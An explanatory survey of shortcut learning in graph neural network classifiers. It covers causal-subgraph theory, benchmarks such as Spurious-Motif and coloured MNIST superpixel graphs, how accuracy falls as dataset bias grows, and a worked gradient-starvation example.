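# Shortcut substructures in graph neural networks: how dataset bias degrades classifiers and what causal-subgraph methods change

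## Graph classifiers, shortcuts and the causal picture

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network whose input is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. One of its main uses is graph classification, which assigns a single label to a whole graph, such as whether a molecule blocks HIV replication. In many such tasks, researchers expect a small part of the graph, called the causal subgraph, to determine the label and the rest to be irrelevant. The irrelevant part can still correlate with the label in the training data, and a network that relies on this correlation classifies well only while the correlation holds. Papers call the part that merely correlates with the label the shortcut, spurious or bias subgraph.

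*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with artificial graphs. Each graph consists of a small pattern, the motif, attached to a larger graph, the base, and the task is to name the motif. Of the graphs with a "house" motif (a square with a triangular roof, five nodes), 90% have a tree as their base, 5% a ladder and 5% a wheel. Suppose that 90% of the graphs with a "cycle" motif likewise have a ladder, and 90% of those with a "crane" motif have a wheel. A classifier that ignores motifs and answers "house" for every tree, "cycle" for every ladder and "crane" for every wheel is then right on 90% of the training graphs. If motifs and bases are instead paired at random, the same classifier is right one time in three.

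### Message passing and pooling

A graph neural network receives a graph as two tables. The adjacency matrix A records which nodes share an edge, and the feature matrix X holds one vector of numbers per node. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms, the edges are bonds, and an atom's vector might encode its element and charge.

Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models for such data fit a single scheme, message passing. Each node v starts with a vector h_v, taken from its features. In every round it gathers a message from each of its neighbours w and then updates its own vector:

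m_v = Σ M(h_v, h_w, e_vw), summed over the neighbours w of v

h′_v = U(h_v, m_v)

Here e_vw describes the edge, for example by its bond type, and training adjusts the functions M and U. After a fixed number of rounds, a readout function combines all the node vectors. The order in which the atoms are listed is arbitrary, so the readout must give the same result for every order. Summing or averaging the vectors meets this requirement, and graph classifiers usually pool them this way into one vector for the graph, which they pass to a final classifier.

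A common choice of update is the Graph Isomorphism Network of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*:

h′_v = MLP((1 + ε) · h_v + Σ h_u), summed over the neighbours u of v

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small ordinary neural network, and ε is a fixed or learned number. In a simple example graph, nodes a, b and c form a triangle, and a fourth node d is connected only to c. Every node has the single feature 1, ε is 0 and there is no MLP, so each round just adds the neighbours' values to a node's own.

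| Node | Neighbours | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| b | a, c | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| c | a, b, d | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| d | c | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Sum (pooled) | | 4 | 12 | 38 |

A plain square also has four nodes and four edges. Each node's value goes from 1 to 3 to 9, giving pooled values of 12 and then 36, so this stripped-down network needs two rounds to tell the two graphs apart. If nodes average over themselves and their neighbours instead of adding, every value stays at 1 in both graphs, and the network can never tell them apart. Xu and colleagues identify this kind of limitation in networks that aggregate by the mean or the maximum.

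The example also shows how a base affects the representation of a motif. If the triangle is the motif and d is a very small base, c has the value 4 rather than 3 after one round only because d is attached to it. Pooling then combines all the node vectors, and nothing in the architecture marks which came from the motif and which from the base. The training graphs that Wu and colleagues generated have about 25 nodes on average, so a house supplies roughly a fifth of the vectors and the base supplies the rest.

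### Average loss and shortcut rules

The standard way to train such a network is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given N training graphs G_i with labels Y_i, it looks for the network f with the smallest average loss,

(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(G_i), Y_i),

where ℓ measures how wrong one prediction is. Only predictions enter this formula. A network that outputs "house" because of the house and a network that outputs "house" because of the tree incur the same loss on a house-tree graph.

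The general idea of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped a range of known failures under one name. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as the real world. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on, and then miss a cow on a beach. In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the arrangement changed.

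Ordinary testing does not detect this. Researchers usually split a dataset at random into training and test sets, so the test set has the same correlations as the training set. In the house example, nine in ten test houses are also attached to trees. Only out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which comes from a different distribution than the training data, can distinguish the rule that uses bases from the one that uses motifs.

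Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) formalize the corresponding goal in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They divide data into environments, each collected under one set of conditions, and seek the classifier f that minimizes the largest expected loss R^e(f) over all environments e, including unseen ones. Without further restrictions, no two-class classifier can guarantee an error rate below 100%, because there could be an environment in which every label is the opposite of its prediction. Any method therefore needs an assumption about what can change between environments and what cannot, which work on graphs usually expresses as a causal diagram.

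### The causal diagram

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, spell the diagram out in some detail. Two hidden variables lie behind each graph. The causal factor C generates the causal subgraph G_c, the shortcut factor S generates the shortcut subgraph G_s, and the two subgraphs together make up the observed graph G. The label Y depends on C. The environment E influences S and leaves C alone. In arrows:

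C → G ← S, C → Y, E → S

An arrow means that changing the first variable can change the second. Notation differs slightly between papers. Wu and colleagues use C and S for the two subgraphs themselves, and *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses B, for bias, where others use S.

No arrow runs from S to Y. Replacing the tree attached to a house with a wheel doesn't change the label, because the graph still contains a house. S and Y are still correlated because both are tied to C. In an example from Wu and colleagues, each motif is attached to its preferred base with probability 0.6 and to each of the two other bases with probability 0.2. If the three motifs are equally common, a graph with a tree base contains a house with probability 0.6, compared with 1/3 for a graph chosen at random. This correlation arises through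 the path S ← C → Y, which the causal literature calls a backdoor path. Once we know that the motif is a house, knowing the base doesn't help predict the label. Y is therefore independent of S given C, written Y ⊥ S | C.

C and S may be correlated because C influences S directly, or because a third variable influences both, as when one data source supplies mostly houses and mostly trees. Fan and colleagues do not distinguish these cases and note only the correlation.

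Gui, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a spurious link can arise even when C and S are independent. A classifier estimates the label given G, which is a common effect (a "collider") of C and S, and knowing a common effect makes its causes informative about each other. For example, if we know only that a graph has 25 nodes and then learn that its base has 20, we can infer that its motif has five. This mechanism requires the classifier to have incomplete information about the graph, since a classifier that had fully recovered C would gain nothing from S.

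### Fully and partially informative invariant features

The diagram leaves open what S depends on besides the environment, and the literature works with two answers. The names come from Ahuja and colleagues, who use "invariant features" for the features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Chen and colleagues carried both over to graphs:

- Fully informative invariant features (FIIF): Y = f(C) and S = g(C, E)
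- Partially informative invariant features (PIIF): Y = f(C) and S = g(Y, E)

These equations leave out random noise, although it matters. Under FIIF, the invariant features contain all the information the input carries about the label. Under PIIF, the label Y helps cause the shortcut S, but changing S still does not change Y.

Fan and colleagues treat the nitrogen dioxide group (NO2) as the cause of mutagenicity, a compound's tendency to cause mutations, and carbon rings as irrelevant. Suppose one laboratory builds most of its NO2 compounds on rings because it has the starting material in stock, while another prefers chains. The skeleton then depends on both the NO2 group and the laboratory, which is FIIF. Rings predict mutagenicity within the first laboratory, but they add no information once we know whether the NO2 group is present. An example of PIIF would be a laboratory that tests each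 compound first, then registers the positives as salts, so that their graphs contain an extra ion. The ion depends on the test result and the laboratory's habits. When the test is wrong, the ion still predicts its result, but the NO2 group does not.

In practice, errors of this kind separate the two cases. If C always determined Y, a shortcut that depends on Y would also depend on C and would add no information about Y. To create PIIF data, Chen and colleagues therefore flipped 5% of the labels and made the node features depend on the resulting labels. A classifier that uses only the motif can match at most about 95% of these labels. If the features follow the labels closely enough, a classifier that uses both the motif and the features will be more accurate on the training distribution, so ERM will favor using the shortcut however much data of the same kind is added.

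FIIF is difficult for a different reason. The best possible predictor does not need S, but training may still not find that predictor, as Ahuja and colleagues show with a two-variable example. In training, a causal variable x and a second variable z are each 0 or 1. The label equals x, and z usually agrees with x. Any linear rule that puts more weight on x than on z, with a suitable threshold, makes no training errors. One such rule predicts 1 whenever x + 0.5z exceeds 0.75. It is right for all four combinations of x and z, but in a new environment where z can reach 2, it wrongly predicts 1 when x = 0 and z = 2. Only a rule with zero weight on z is safe in every environment, but it has the same training error as the others. Adding more training environments of the same kind does not help. Which error-free rule a network ends up with depends on what it learns most easily.

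Ahuja and colleagues consider most human-labelled datasets to be FIIF because people label digits, for example, by their shape and not their colour. They make an exception for blurred objects, which people may identify partly from the background. The house-and-tree graphs are also FIIF. A single dataset can combine both types.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

A second distinction concerns what changes between training and test data. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for graph learning under distribution shift, uses the standard definitions. A covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, P(X), but not the distribution of labels for a given input, P(Y|X). A concept shift changes P(Y|X).

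Their motif dataset has a split for each kind of shift. In the covariate split, the training graphs have wheels, trees and ladders as bases, while the test graphs have paths, which never occur in training. Neither set links any base to a particular motif. In the concept split, the bases stay the same but their link to the motifs changes. Houses appear with wheels, cycles with trees and cranes with ladders at rates of 95% to 99% in training, and the test set removes this link. The house-and-tree case is a concept shift in this sense.

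The definitions do not fit graphs neatly. If the motif fully determines the label, the distribution of labels given the base alone shifts, while P(Y|X) for the whole graph stays the same. Breaking the link between motif and base also changes how often each combination of the two occurs, so P(X) shifts as well. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that a concept shift always brings some covariate shift. Usage varies for the same reason. Ahuja and colleagues classify a coloured-digit dataset as covariate shift, even though colour predicts the digit in training but not at test time, which the GOOD benchmark would count as a concept shift.

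### What the word "causal" rests on

In synthetic data, a program attaches a motif to a base graph and derives the label from the motif, so we know exactly which edges belong to the causal subgraph G_c.

For real graphs, the existence of such a subgraph is an assumption. Gui and colleagues state this in their 2023 paper, giving the example of a molecule whose property depends only on a functional motif. How plausible the assumption is depends on the property. The GOOD benchmark treats a molecule's size and scaffold (its structural core) as features that should not determine the label, for both HIV inhibition and solubility. This is hard to defend for solubility, because a larger carbon skeleton generally makes a molecule less soluble in water.

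The label may also depend on a part of the graph that cannot be cleanly separated from the rest. Wu and colleagues describe graphs made of several identical motifs, where the type of motif determines the label and the shortcut is how the motifs connect, in a line or in a ring. Splitting the ring to remove the shortcut can damage the motifs, and Wu and colleagues place such cases outside the scope of their method. Even when a clean separation is possible, a feature whose relation to the label holds across environments may not cause the label. Ahuja and colleagues note that invariant features are causal in many of the examples in the literature, but not all.

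## How benchmarks plant a shortcut in graph data

With real graphs, a drop in accuracy on new data can have many causes. Benchmark designers therefore generate graphs from known parts and decide how often each label appears with each kind of background. They train a network on these graphs and test it on others in which the background carries no information about the label.

### Spurious-Motif

Several later benchmarks build on Spurious-Motif, which Wu and colleagues created to test their own method, DIR (short for "discovering invariant rationales"). It has 18,000 graphs: 9,000 for training, 3,000 for validation (deciding when to stop training) and 6,000 for testing. A program makes each training graph in three steps:

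1. Pick a motif with equal probability: a cycle, a house or a crane. The motif alone determines the label.
2. Pick a base: a tree, a ladder or a wheel. The base that matches the motif has probability b, and each of the other two has probability (1 − b)/2.
3. Attach the motif to the base and give every node random features.

If C is the number of the motif and S the number of the base, the rule in the second step is

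P(S) = b · 1(S = C) + (1 − b)/2 · 1(S ≠ C),

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Because the node features are random, a network can classify these graphs only by their wiring.

Under the pairing of the earlier house-and-tree example, 1,000 graphs of each motif have these bases on average at b = 0.9:

| | Tree | Ladder | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 900 | 50 | 50 |
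| Cycle | 50 | 900 | 50 |
| Crane | 50 | 50 | 900 |

The rule that uses only the base correctly classifies the 2,700 of 3,000 training graphs on the diagonal of this table. In general, its training accuracy equals b. In the test set, the program pairs motifs and bases at random, so the rule's accuracy drops to 33.3%. A rule that uses the motif scores 100% on both sets.

The planted shortcut disappears at b = 1/3, where all three bases are equally likely for every motif. Wu and colleagues call this setting balanced and also train at b = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At b = 0.9, about 900 of the 9,000 training graphs are conflicting, meaning their base points to a wrong label. The base rule makes mistakes only on these graphs, so they are the only training examples that favor the motif over the base.

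Wu and colleagues number the bases in two different ways within the paper, so the house is paired with the tree under one numbering and with the ladder under the other. This does not affect b, but it could affect how hard the task is, since a ladder consists of squares and a house contains a square.

### Background colour as the shortcut

Fan and colleagues planted a different kind of shortcut in CMNIST-75sp, which starts from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They first colour the background of each image, with one preferred colour per digit, such as red for 0, green for 1 and blue for 2. An algorithm then divides the image into at most 75 superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each superpixel becomes a node with five features (two coordinates and three colour values), and edges connect it to the nearest superpixels. The graphs have 61 nodes and 489 edges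 on average. The dataset contains 10,000 graphs for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

CFashion-75sp and CKuzushiji-75sp are built the same way from pictures of fashion products and of handwritten hiragana, a Japanese script. Fan and colleagues rate the digits as easy, the fashion products as medium and the hiragana as hard.

Their bias degree has a slightly different definition from the one in Spurious-Motif. A bias degree of 0.9 means that 90% of the zeros get a red background and the other 10% get a random colour. If the random draw covers all ten colours, a tenth of those zeros also turn out red, for a total of 91%. In Spurious-Motif, b is already the total. With d for the bias degree of Fan and colleagues and k for the number of classes, the conversion is

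b = d + (1 − d)/k.

With ten classes, b and d are close, but with three classes, b = 0.9 corresponds to d = 0.85, and b = 0.5 to only d = 0.25. The same nominal bias also leaves more accuracy to lose when there are more classes. When the link disappears, the accuracy of a rule that uses only the colour falls from 91% to 10%, while that of the base rule in Spurious-Motif falls from 90% to 33.3%.

A more important difference is that the shortcut in Spurious-Motif is in the wiring, so a network has to pass messages to detect it, while in CMNIST-75sp every background node has the colour among its own features. A plain average over the nodes therefore largely recovers the colour. This matters for methods that use an edge mask, a set of weights between 0 and 1 that assigns each edge to the causal subgraph or to the shortcut. The mask of Fan and colleagues changes the adjacency matrix A but not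 the feature matrix X, so the coloured nodes can still contribute to the pooled vector even if the mask removes every background edge.

### Two shortcuts at once, and one shift at a time

Chen and colleagues generated their own version of Spurious-Motif, called SPMotif-Struc, with the same pairing rule and random node features. It has 9,000 training graphs, 3,000 validation graphs and 3,000 test graphs, with bias values of 0.33, 0.6 and 0.9.

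Their harder dataset, SPMotif-Mixed, adds a second shortcut. All nodes of a graph get the same feature value, which equals the number of the correct label with probability b and each of the two other numbers with probability (1 − b)/2. If the program draws the base and the feature value independently after choosing the motif, the two shortcuts indicate the same label in 81.5% of the training graphs at b = 0.9, and that label is correct in 99.4% of these cases. When they disagree, they are equally reliable, so a rule that combines them is still right only 90% of the time. Nearly all its mistakes fall on the graphs where the shortcuts disagree.

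Gui and colleagues went the other way with GOOD-Motif and separated shifts that Spurious-Motif combines. Besides the splits by type of base described earlier, it has splits by size of base:

| What shifts | Covariate split | Concept split |
|---|---|---|
| Type of base | Train on wheels, trees and ladders, validate on stars, test on paths | Each motif has a preferred base, at rates of 99%, 97% and 95% in the three training environments; the link is weak in validation and absent in testing |
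| Size of base | Train on the three smallest of five size ranges, test on the largest | Size goes with the label in training, weakly in validation and not at all in testing |

In both size splits, the program matches types of base to motifs at random.

All these datasets draw on a handful of shapes. In *Rethinking Causal Relationships Learning in Graph Neural Networks*, Gao, Yao and colleagues (2023) built a more varied generator, the Causal Relationship Configurable Graph dataset (CRCG). It has 25 types of subgraph, four ways to join them and 25 ways to generate node features, whereas Spurious-Motif has six types of subgraph, one way to join them and one way to generate node features. Gao and colleagues count 3,750 possible combinations for CRCG and 36 for Spurious-Motif. They reach 36 by counting every pairing of the six shapes, but only nine motif-base pairs occur in Spurious-Motif.

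A CRCG graph has three components: causal factors that determine the label, confounders that only correlate with it, and independent noise. Gao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a confounder must be caused by either the causal factors or something that causes them. They therefore let the causal factors determine part of the confounder with an adjustable probability in the training set, and remove this link in the test set. They measure the link's strength as the increase in the confounder's probability when its causal factor is present, so 0 means no bias, as it does for Fan and colleagues.

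Because the noise component is separate, Gao and colleagues could test its effect with no confounder in the data. As they raised the noise setting from 0 to 1 to 2, the accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) fell from 48.3% to 35.2% and then to 24.9%. A graph can therefore become harder to classify even without a shortcut.

### What the tests measure

Fan and colleagues test each network on two main sets. The biased test set has the same bias degree as the training set, while in the unbiased test set colours and digits are independent. A network can do well on the biased set by using the digit, the colour or both, so its score there is informative only when compared with its score on the unbiased set.

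Even in an unbiased test set, the background matches the label by chance in one graph out of k. The overall accuracy is therefore

accuracy = (1/k) · A₁ + (1 − 1/k) · A₂,

where A₁ is the accuracy on graphs whose background matches and A₂ the accuracy on the rest. With three classes, a network that classifies every matching graph correctly and 40% of the others scores 60%. The overall figure makes it look better than it is on the graphs where the shortcut misleads.

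A classifier can score low on an unbiased set even without relying on the shortcut. Gui and colleagues made their own coloured-digit graphs, and ERM reached only 77.3% on a version without any shift. Some of the error on such data occurs because digits are hard to recognise from a few dozen patches.

Other tests use backgrounds that never occur in training, such as the paths in GOOD-Motif. Wang, Chang and Lin (2024), in *Mitigating Graph Covariate Shift via Score-Based Out-of-Distribution Augmentation*, use the term covariate shift only for this case. They call it a correlation shift when the backgrounds did occur in training and only their link to the labels changes, as with the random pairings in Spurious-Motif.

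A network's failure on new backgrounds is weak evidence that it learned a shortcut. GOOD-Motif's covariate split by base type contains no shortcut, yet accuracy under empirical risk minimization (ERM) still fell from 92.6% on familiar bases to 68.7% on paths.

Fan and colleagues also test on ten colours that are meant to be new, but one of them, cyan (RGB 0, 255, 255), is the training colour of the digit 5. Another, (255, 127, 36), is close to the orange of the digit 6, (255, 128, 0). If the ten colours are equally common, a tenth of this test set has a background that the network has learned to associate with 5.

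Synthetic data allows a more direct check of methods that extract a subgraph before they classify, because the true motif is known. Wu and colleagues report Precision@5, the share of the five highest-ranked edges that belong to the motif. How good a score is depends on the size of the graph. A house has six edges, so a random ranking would score about 0.17 on a graph with 35 edges, the training average, and about 0.05 on one with 131, the test average. DIR scores 0.257 in the balanced setting and 0.192 at b = 0.9. Precision@5 ignores edges ranked below fifth, so a method can score 1 and still include much of the base in its subgraph.

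### The size shift in Spurious-Motif

Edge counts differ between the training and test sets because Wu and colleagues deliberately included larger bases in the test set, to widen the difference from the training data. Training graphs have 25.4 nodes on average and test graphs have 88.7. A low test score therefore reflects the effect of graph size as well as that of the planted shortcut.

Pooling suggests one way in which size can do damage. If n_C of a graph's n nodes belong to the motif, mean pooling gives

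h = (n_C/n) · c + (1 − n_C/n) · s,

where c is the average vector of the motif's nodes and s that of the base's nodes. A house supplies about 20% of the average in a typical training graph and under 6% in a typical test graph. A classifier that has learned to recognise the house correctly may therefore still miss it, because the signal is less than a third as strong as in training.

Methods that extract a fixed share of the edges have a further problem when test graphs are larger than training graphs. On Spurious-Motif, DIR keeps 25% of the edges in each graph. In a training graph this is about nine edges, enough to include all six edges of a house motif. In a test graph it is about 33, so at least 27 must come from the base, however well DIR ranks the edges.

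On GOOD-Motif, unfamiliar graph sizes lowered ERM's accuracy by almost four times as many points as a strong shortcut did. In the covariate split by size, where bases and motifs are paired at random, ERM scored 92.3% on graphs of familiar size and 51.7% on the largest graphs. In the concept split by type of base, which tests the shortcut, its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 81.4%.

Chen and colleagues' results on SPMotif-Struc, which also includes the size shift, support the same conclusion. At b = 0.33, with no planted bias, ERM scored 59.5%. When they shuffled the training and test data together before splitting them, so that the network also trained on large graphs, ERM scored 88.7%. Raising b to 0.9 lowered the score from 59.5% to 49.6%. About three quarters of the 39-point gap between the shuffled result and the result at b = 0.9 was therefore present without a planted shortcut.

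Chen and colleagues also generated versions with and without the size shift. The shift lowered accuracy and made it vary more from run to run. At low bias, the k-GNN, a more expressive type of network, did best without the shift but fell behind with it.

The validation set does not correct for any of this. In Spurious-Motif, its graphs pair motifs and bases at random but average only 26.1 nodes, so it favours networks that ignore the base but does not test how they handle size. Building an unbiased validation set for real data also requires knowing the shortcut in advance. The validation sets of Fan and colleagues still have a bias degree of 0.5. The choice of validation set made little difference for ERM on GOOD-Motif. In the concept split by type of base, ERM scored 80.9% when Gui and colleagues selected the network on data that resembled the training set and 81.4% when they selected it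 on shifted data.

### Two baselines for the same setting

In the balanced setting Wu and colleagues report 43.0% for ERM, 16.5 points below the 59.5% of Chen and colleagues. Both follow the same recipe for the graphs, train on 9,000 of them and include the size shift. The differences lie mostly in the network and its training:

| | Wu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, no planted bias | 43.0% | 59.5% |
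| ERM, b = 0.9 | 33.6% | 49.6% |
| Test graphs | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Network | Local Extremum GNN, 32 values per node | Three-layer graph convolutional network, 32 values per node, with batch normalisation and skip connections |
| Pooling | Mean | Mean |
| Weight updates | Full gradient descent, at most 400 epochs | Batches of 32 graphs, at least 20 epochs |
| Early stopping | After 5 epochs without improvement | The same, but only after the first 20 epochs |

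An epoch is one pass through the training data. Full gradient descent, taken literally, updates the weights once per epoch, so it makes at most 400 updates, or fewer if training stops early. Batches of 32 give about 280 updates per epoch, or more than 5,600 in the first 20 epochs. Chen and colleagues added the 20-epoch minimum to avoid underfitting. Wu and colleagues' network may have had too little training. However, neither paper varies these settings one at a time, and the two sets of generated graphs may also differ in the sizes of their bases.

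Results may also disagree because of how researchers choose the final network. Wu and colleagues write that they select it by its validation performance. Chen and colleagues inspected the released code for DIR and found that it instead keeps the network from the last epoch. They say this is why their results for DIR differ from the published ones. It is unclear whether the same applies to the ERM baseline.

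A network's starting accuracy limits how much harm a shortcut can appear to do. With three classes, guessing gives 33.3%, so the ERM network of Wu and colleagues, which starts at 43.0%, can lose only about ten points before it reaches chance. It loses almost all of them by b = 0.9. The network of Chen and colleagues loses about as many points, but it starts 26 points above chance and ends well above it. A Spurious-Motif score is therefore comparable only with an ERM score from the same experiment, and that experiment must include the balanced setting to separate the effect of the planted shortcut from everything else that makes the test graphs hard.

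## How accuracy falls as bias grows, and why

Fan and colleagues trained three ordinary networks on their coloured graphs at bias degrees of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, then tested them on the unbiased test sets. The networks were a graph convolutional network (GCN), which averages over neighbours, a Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), and GCNII, a GCN variant that feeds each node's original features back in at every layer. Each had four layers and trained for 200 epochs on 10,000 graphs. The scores are averages over four runs.

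| Dataset | Network | 0.8 (about 1,800 conflicting graphs) | 0.9 (about 900) | 0.95 (about 450) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST-75sp (digits) | GCN | 50.4% | 29.0% | 13.5% |
| | GIN | 57.8% | 36.8% | 16.0% |
| | GCNII | 69.7% | 57.7% | 41.0% |
| CFashion-75sp | GCN | 63.6% | 57.2% | 47.7% |
| | GIN | 64.3% | 58.0% | 49.7% |
| | GCNII | 66.7% | 60.6% | 53.2% |
| CKuzushiji-75sp (hiragana) | GCN | 38.5% | 28.4% | 20.7% |
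| | GIN | 41.8% | 30.1% | 21.2% |
| | GCNII | 48.5% | 36.2% | 25.6% |

On the biased digit test set, accuracy instead rises with the bias and stays close to the bias degree, which is roughly the accuracy a rule using only colour would achieve.

The digit determines the label in every one of these graphs, while the colour rule is wrong on about 9% of the training graphs at a bias degree of 0.9. Networks rely on the shortcut even though the digit is, in principle, the better predictor. In practice, colour may predict the label better at all three bias degrees if networks recognise these digits no more accurately than the 77.3% that ordinary training reached on Gui and colleagues' unshifted graphs.

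Each step to the right in the table halves the number of conflicting graphs and lowers accuracy by a broadly similar amount: 12 to 21 points on the digits, 8 to 12 on the hiragana and 6 to 10 on the fashion products. The number of conflicting graphs is therefore a better guide to the drop in accuracy than the bias degree, which hardly changes between 0.9 and 0.95. Accuracy falls least on the fashion graphs, although Fan and colleagues rate them as harder than the digits. This may be because clothes fill more of the picture and leave fewer coloured patches, but the experiment does not test this.

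At a bias of 0.95, the GCN's 13.5% accuracy on the digits is barely above the 10% that a classifier using only colour would score. If the GCN correctly classifies every graph with a matching colour, it is right on only about 4% of the others, which is worse than guessing. At a bias of 0.8, the same calculation gives 45%.

The networks seem to have learned the digits poorly, rather than learning them well but giving more weight to colour. If they had learned the digits well, new colours should help, because most of them point to no particular digit. Both networks instead did worse on mostly new colours. At the three bias degrees, the GCN scored 36.9%, 23.1% and 11.9%, and GCNII scored 53.5%, 45.5% and 32.6%. However, unfamiliar colours may also disturb a network that can recognise the digits.

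Accuracy also falls as bias grows on the motif benchmarks, but by less. Their test sets have a size shift, so only the change along a row reflects the planted shortcut.

| Dataset | No bias | b = 0.5 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious-Motif | 43.0% | 39.7% | – | 38.9% | 33.6% |
| SPMotif-Struc | 59.5% | – | 55.5% | – | 49.6% |
| SPMotif-Mixed | 58.2% | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |

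The last two rows come from Chen and colleagues and start with almost the same accuracy, but by b = 0.9 the version with two shortcuts loses 17 points and the version with one loses 10. A network can read the additional shortcut from the node features without passing any messages. Scores varied between runs by three to eight points, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain.

Most methods in that experiment classified more than 99% of the training graphs correctly. The base rule classifies only 90% correctly at b = 0.9, so the networks must also have fitted nearly all the conflicting graphs, but that fit did not generalize to the test set.

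More recent tests confirm the failure on other architectures. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) used digit graphs in which the colour of the patches in two corners depends on the label in training but is random in testing. The GCN scored 26.3%, a graph attention network (GAT) 22.6% and GraphSAGE 31.5%. The paper gives GIN's score as 0.20%, but this may be a proportion (20%) printed among percentages, because a network that followed random colours would still score about 10%.

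Their second dataset, ER-color, has two classes, each with its own motif in a random graph of 50 nodes. Every training graph also contains one node whose colour reveals the label, but no test graph does. The four architectures averaged between 50.9% and 60.4% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. When Younesian and colleagues marked the relevant nodes in every training graph and penalised reliance on the others, the averages rose to between 70.5% and 74.3%. The networks could therefore learn the motifs at least some of the time. The same method improved accuracy much less on the digit graphs, and it made GraphSAGE slightly worse.

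### A worked example with two features

A small calculation shows how a less reliable feature can hold back a perfect one. It is a derivation and not a measurement on graph networks. Take n training graphs with labels y = +1 or −1, and reduce each graph to two numbers. The causal feature c always equals y. The shortcut feature s equals y with probability b and −y otherwise. A logistic classifier computes the score

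f = w_c · c + w_s · s

and predicts the sign of f. Its loss on a graph is log(1 + exp(−y·f)). Gradient descent then increases w_c in proportion to

pull on w_c = Σ σ(−y·f), summed over all graphs, with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The term σ(−y·f) is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label, so a graph pulls less on the causal weight as this probability falls. At the start, both weights are zero, so every graph has a wrong-label probability of 1/2 and the total pull is n/2.

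Suppose that training fits the shortcut first, while w_c is still close to zero. The best value of w_s makes the classifier exactly as confident as the shortcut is reliable, so σ(w_s) = b. The bn aligned graphs now have a wrong-label probability of 1 − b, and the (1 − b)n conflicting graphs have one of b. The pull on the causal weight is

bn · (1 − b) + (1 − b)n · b = 2b(1 − b)n,

which is 4b(1 − b) times the pull at the start. With 1,000 graphs and b = 0.9, it falls from 500 to 180.

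When b is high, the causal weight w_c must also grow larger before it exceeds the shortcut weight w_s, which is when the classifier starts getting conflicting graphs right. If w_s always adjusts immediately to its best value for the current w_c, the two weights become equal at ½ · ln((3b − 1)/(1 − b)). Integrating the pull on w_c up to that point gives the training time.

| b | Pull after the shortcut is fitted (n = 1,000) | Ratio to the starting pull | Causal weight needed | Time needed, relative to b = 0.8 |
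|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 320 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 0.36 | 1.42 | 2.7 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 0.19 | 1.81 | 6.4 |

The example assumes that the model learns the shortcut first, but the shortcut's reliability alone does not justify this. At the start, the pull on w_s is (2b − 1)n/2, or 400 at b = 0.9, compared with 500 for the causal weight. The shortcut must therefore be the stronger signal to be learned first. If s takes the values ±a instead of ±1, its contribution to the score grows a² times as fast, because a larger input increases both the pull on the weight and the weight's effect on the score. The model then learns the shortcut first if a²(2b − 1) > 1, or a > 1.12 at b = 0.9. In ER-color, the telltale node has a feature value of 100, while ordinary colours have 1.

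*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes this distinction using two terms from Hermann and colleagues. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the training labels, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the example, b sets the shortcut's predictivity and a sets its availability.

The calculation also assumes two classes and two ready-made features, whereas a real network has to learn to compute the features from the graph. In the calculation, a conflicting graph can be fitted only through the causal feature. It therefore predicts only a delay, because the pull of the conflicting graphs never reaches zero while b is below 1, and with enough training the causal weight overtakes the shortcut weight. A real network can memorise the conflicting graphs by their individual details, which ends their pull early. Chen and colleagues report training accuracy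 above 99%, which is consistent with memorisation but doesn't show how the networks fitted those graphs.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named the general effect gradient starvation. It considers a class in which every example has one feature and only a fraction λ also has another. The network soon fits all the examples using the frequent feature, so the rarer one gets little gradient and is learned slowly.

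*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turned the idea into a theorem about where training ends up, not only about its speed. It treats a very wide network as a linear function of its weights and splits the network's behaviour into features, each with a strength s_i and a final response z_i*, which measures how much the trained network uses it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the response to feature 2:

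dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0.

The theorem proves this inequality for two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss with a penalty on large weights, and two weakly coupled features, of which feature 1 is the stronger. The penalty stops the weights at a finite point where the weaker feature may still be underused. The worked example above has no such penalty, so it has no permanent loss.

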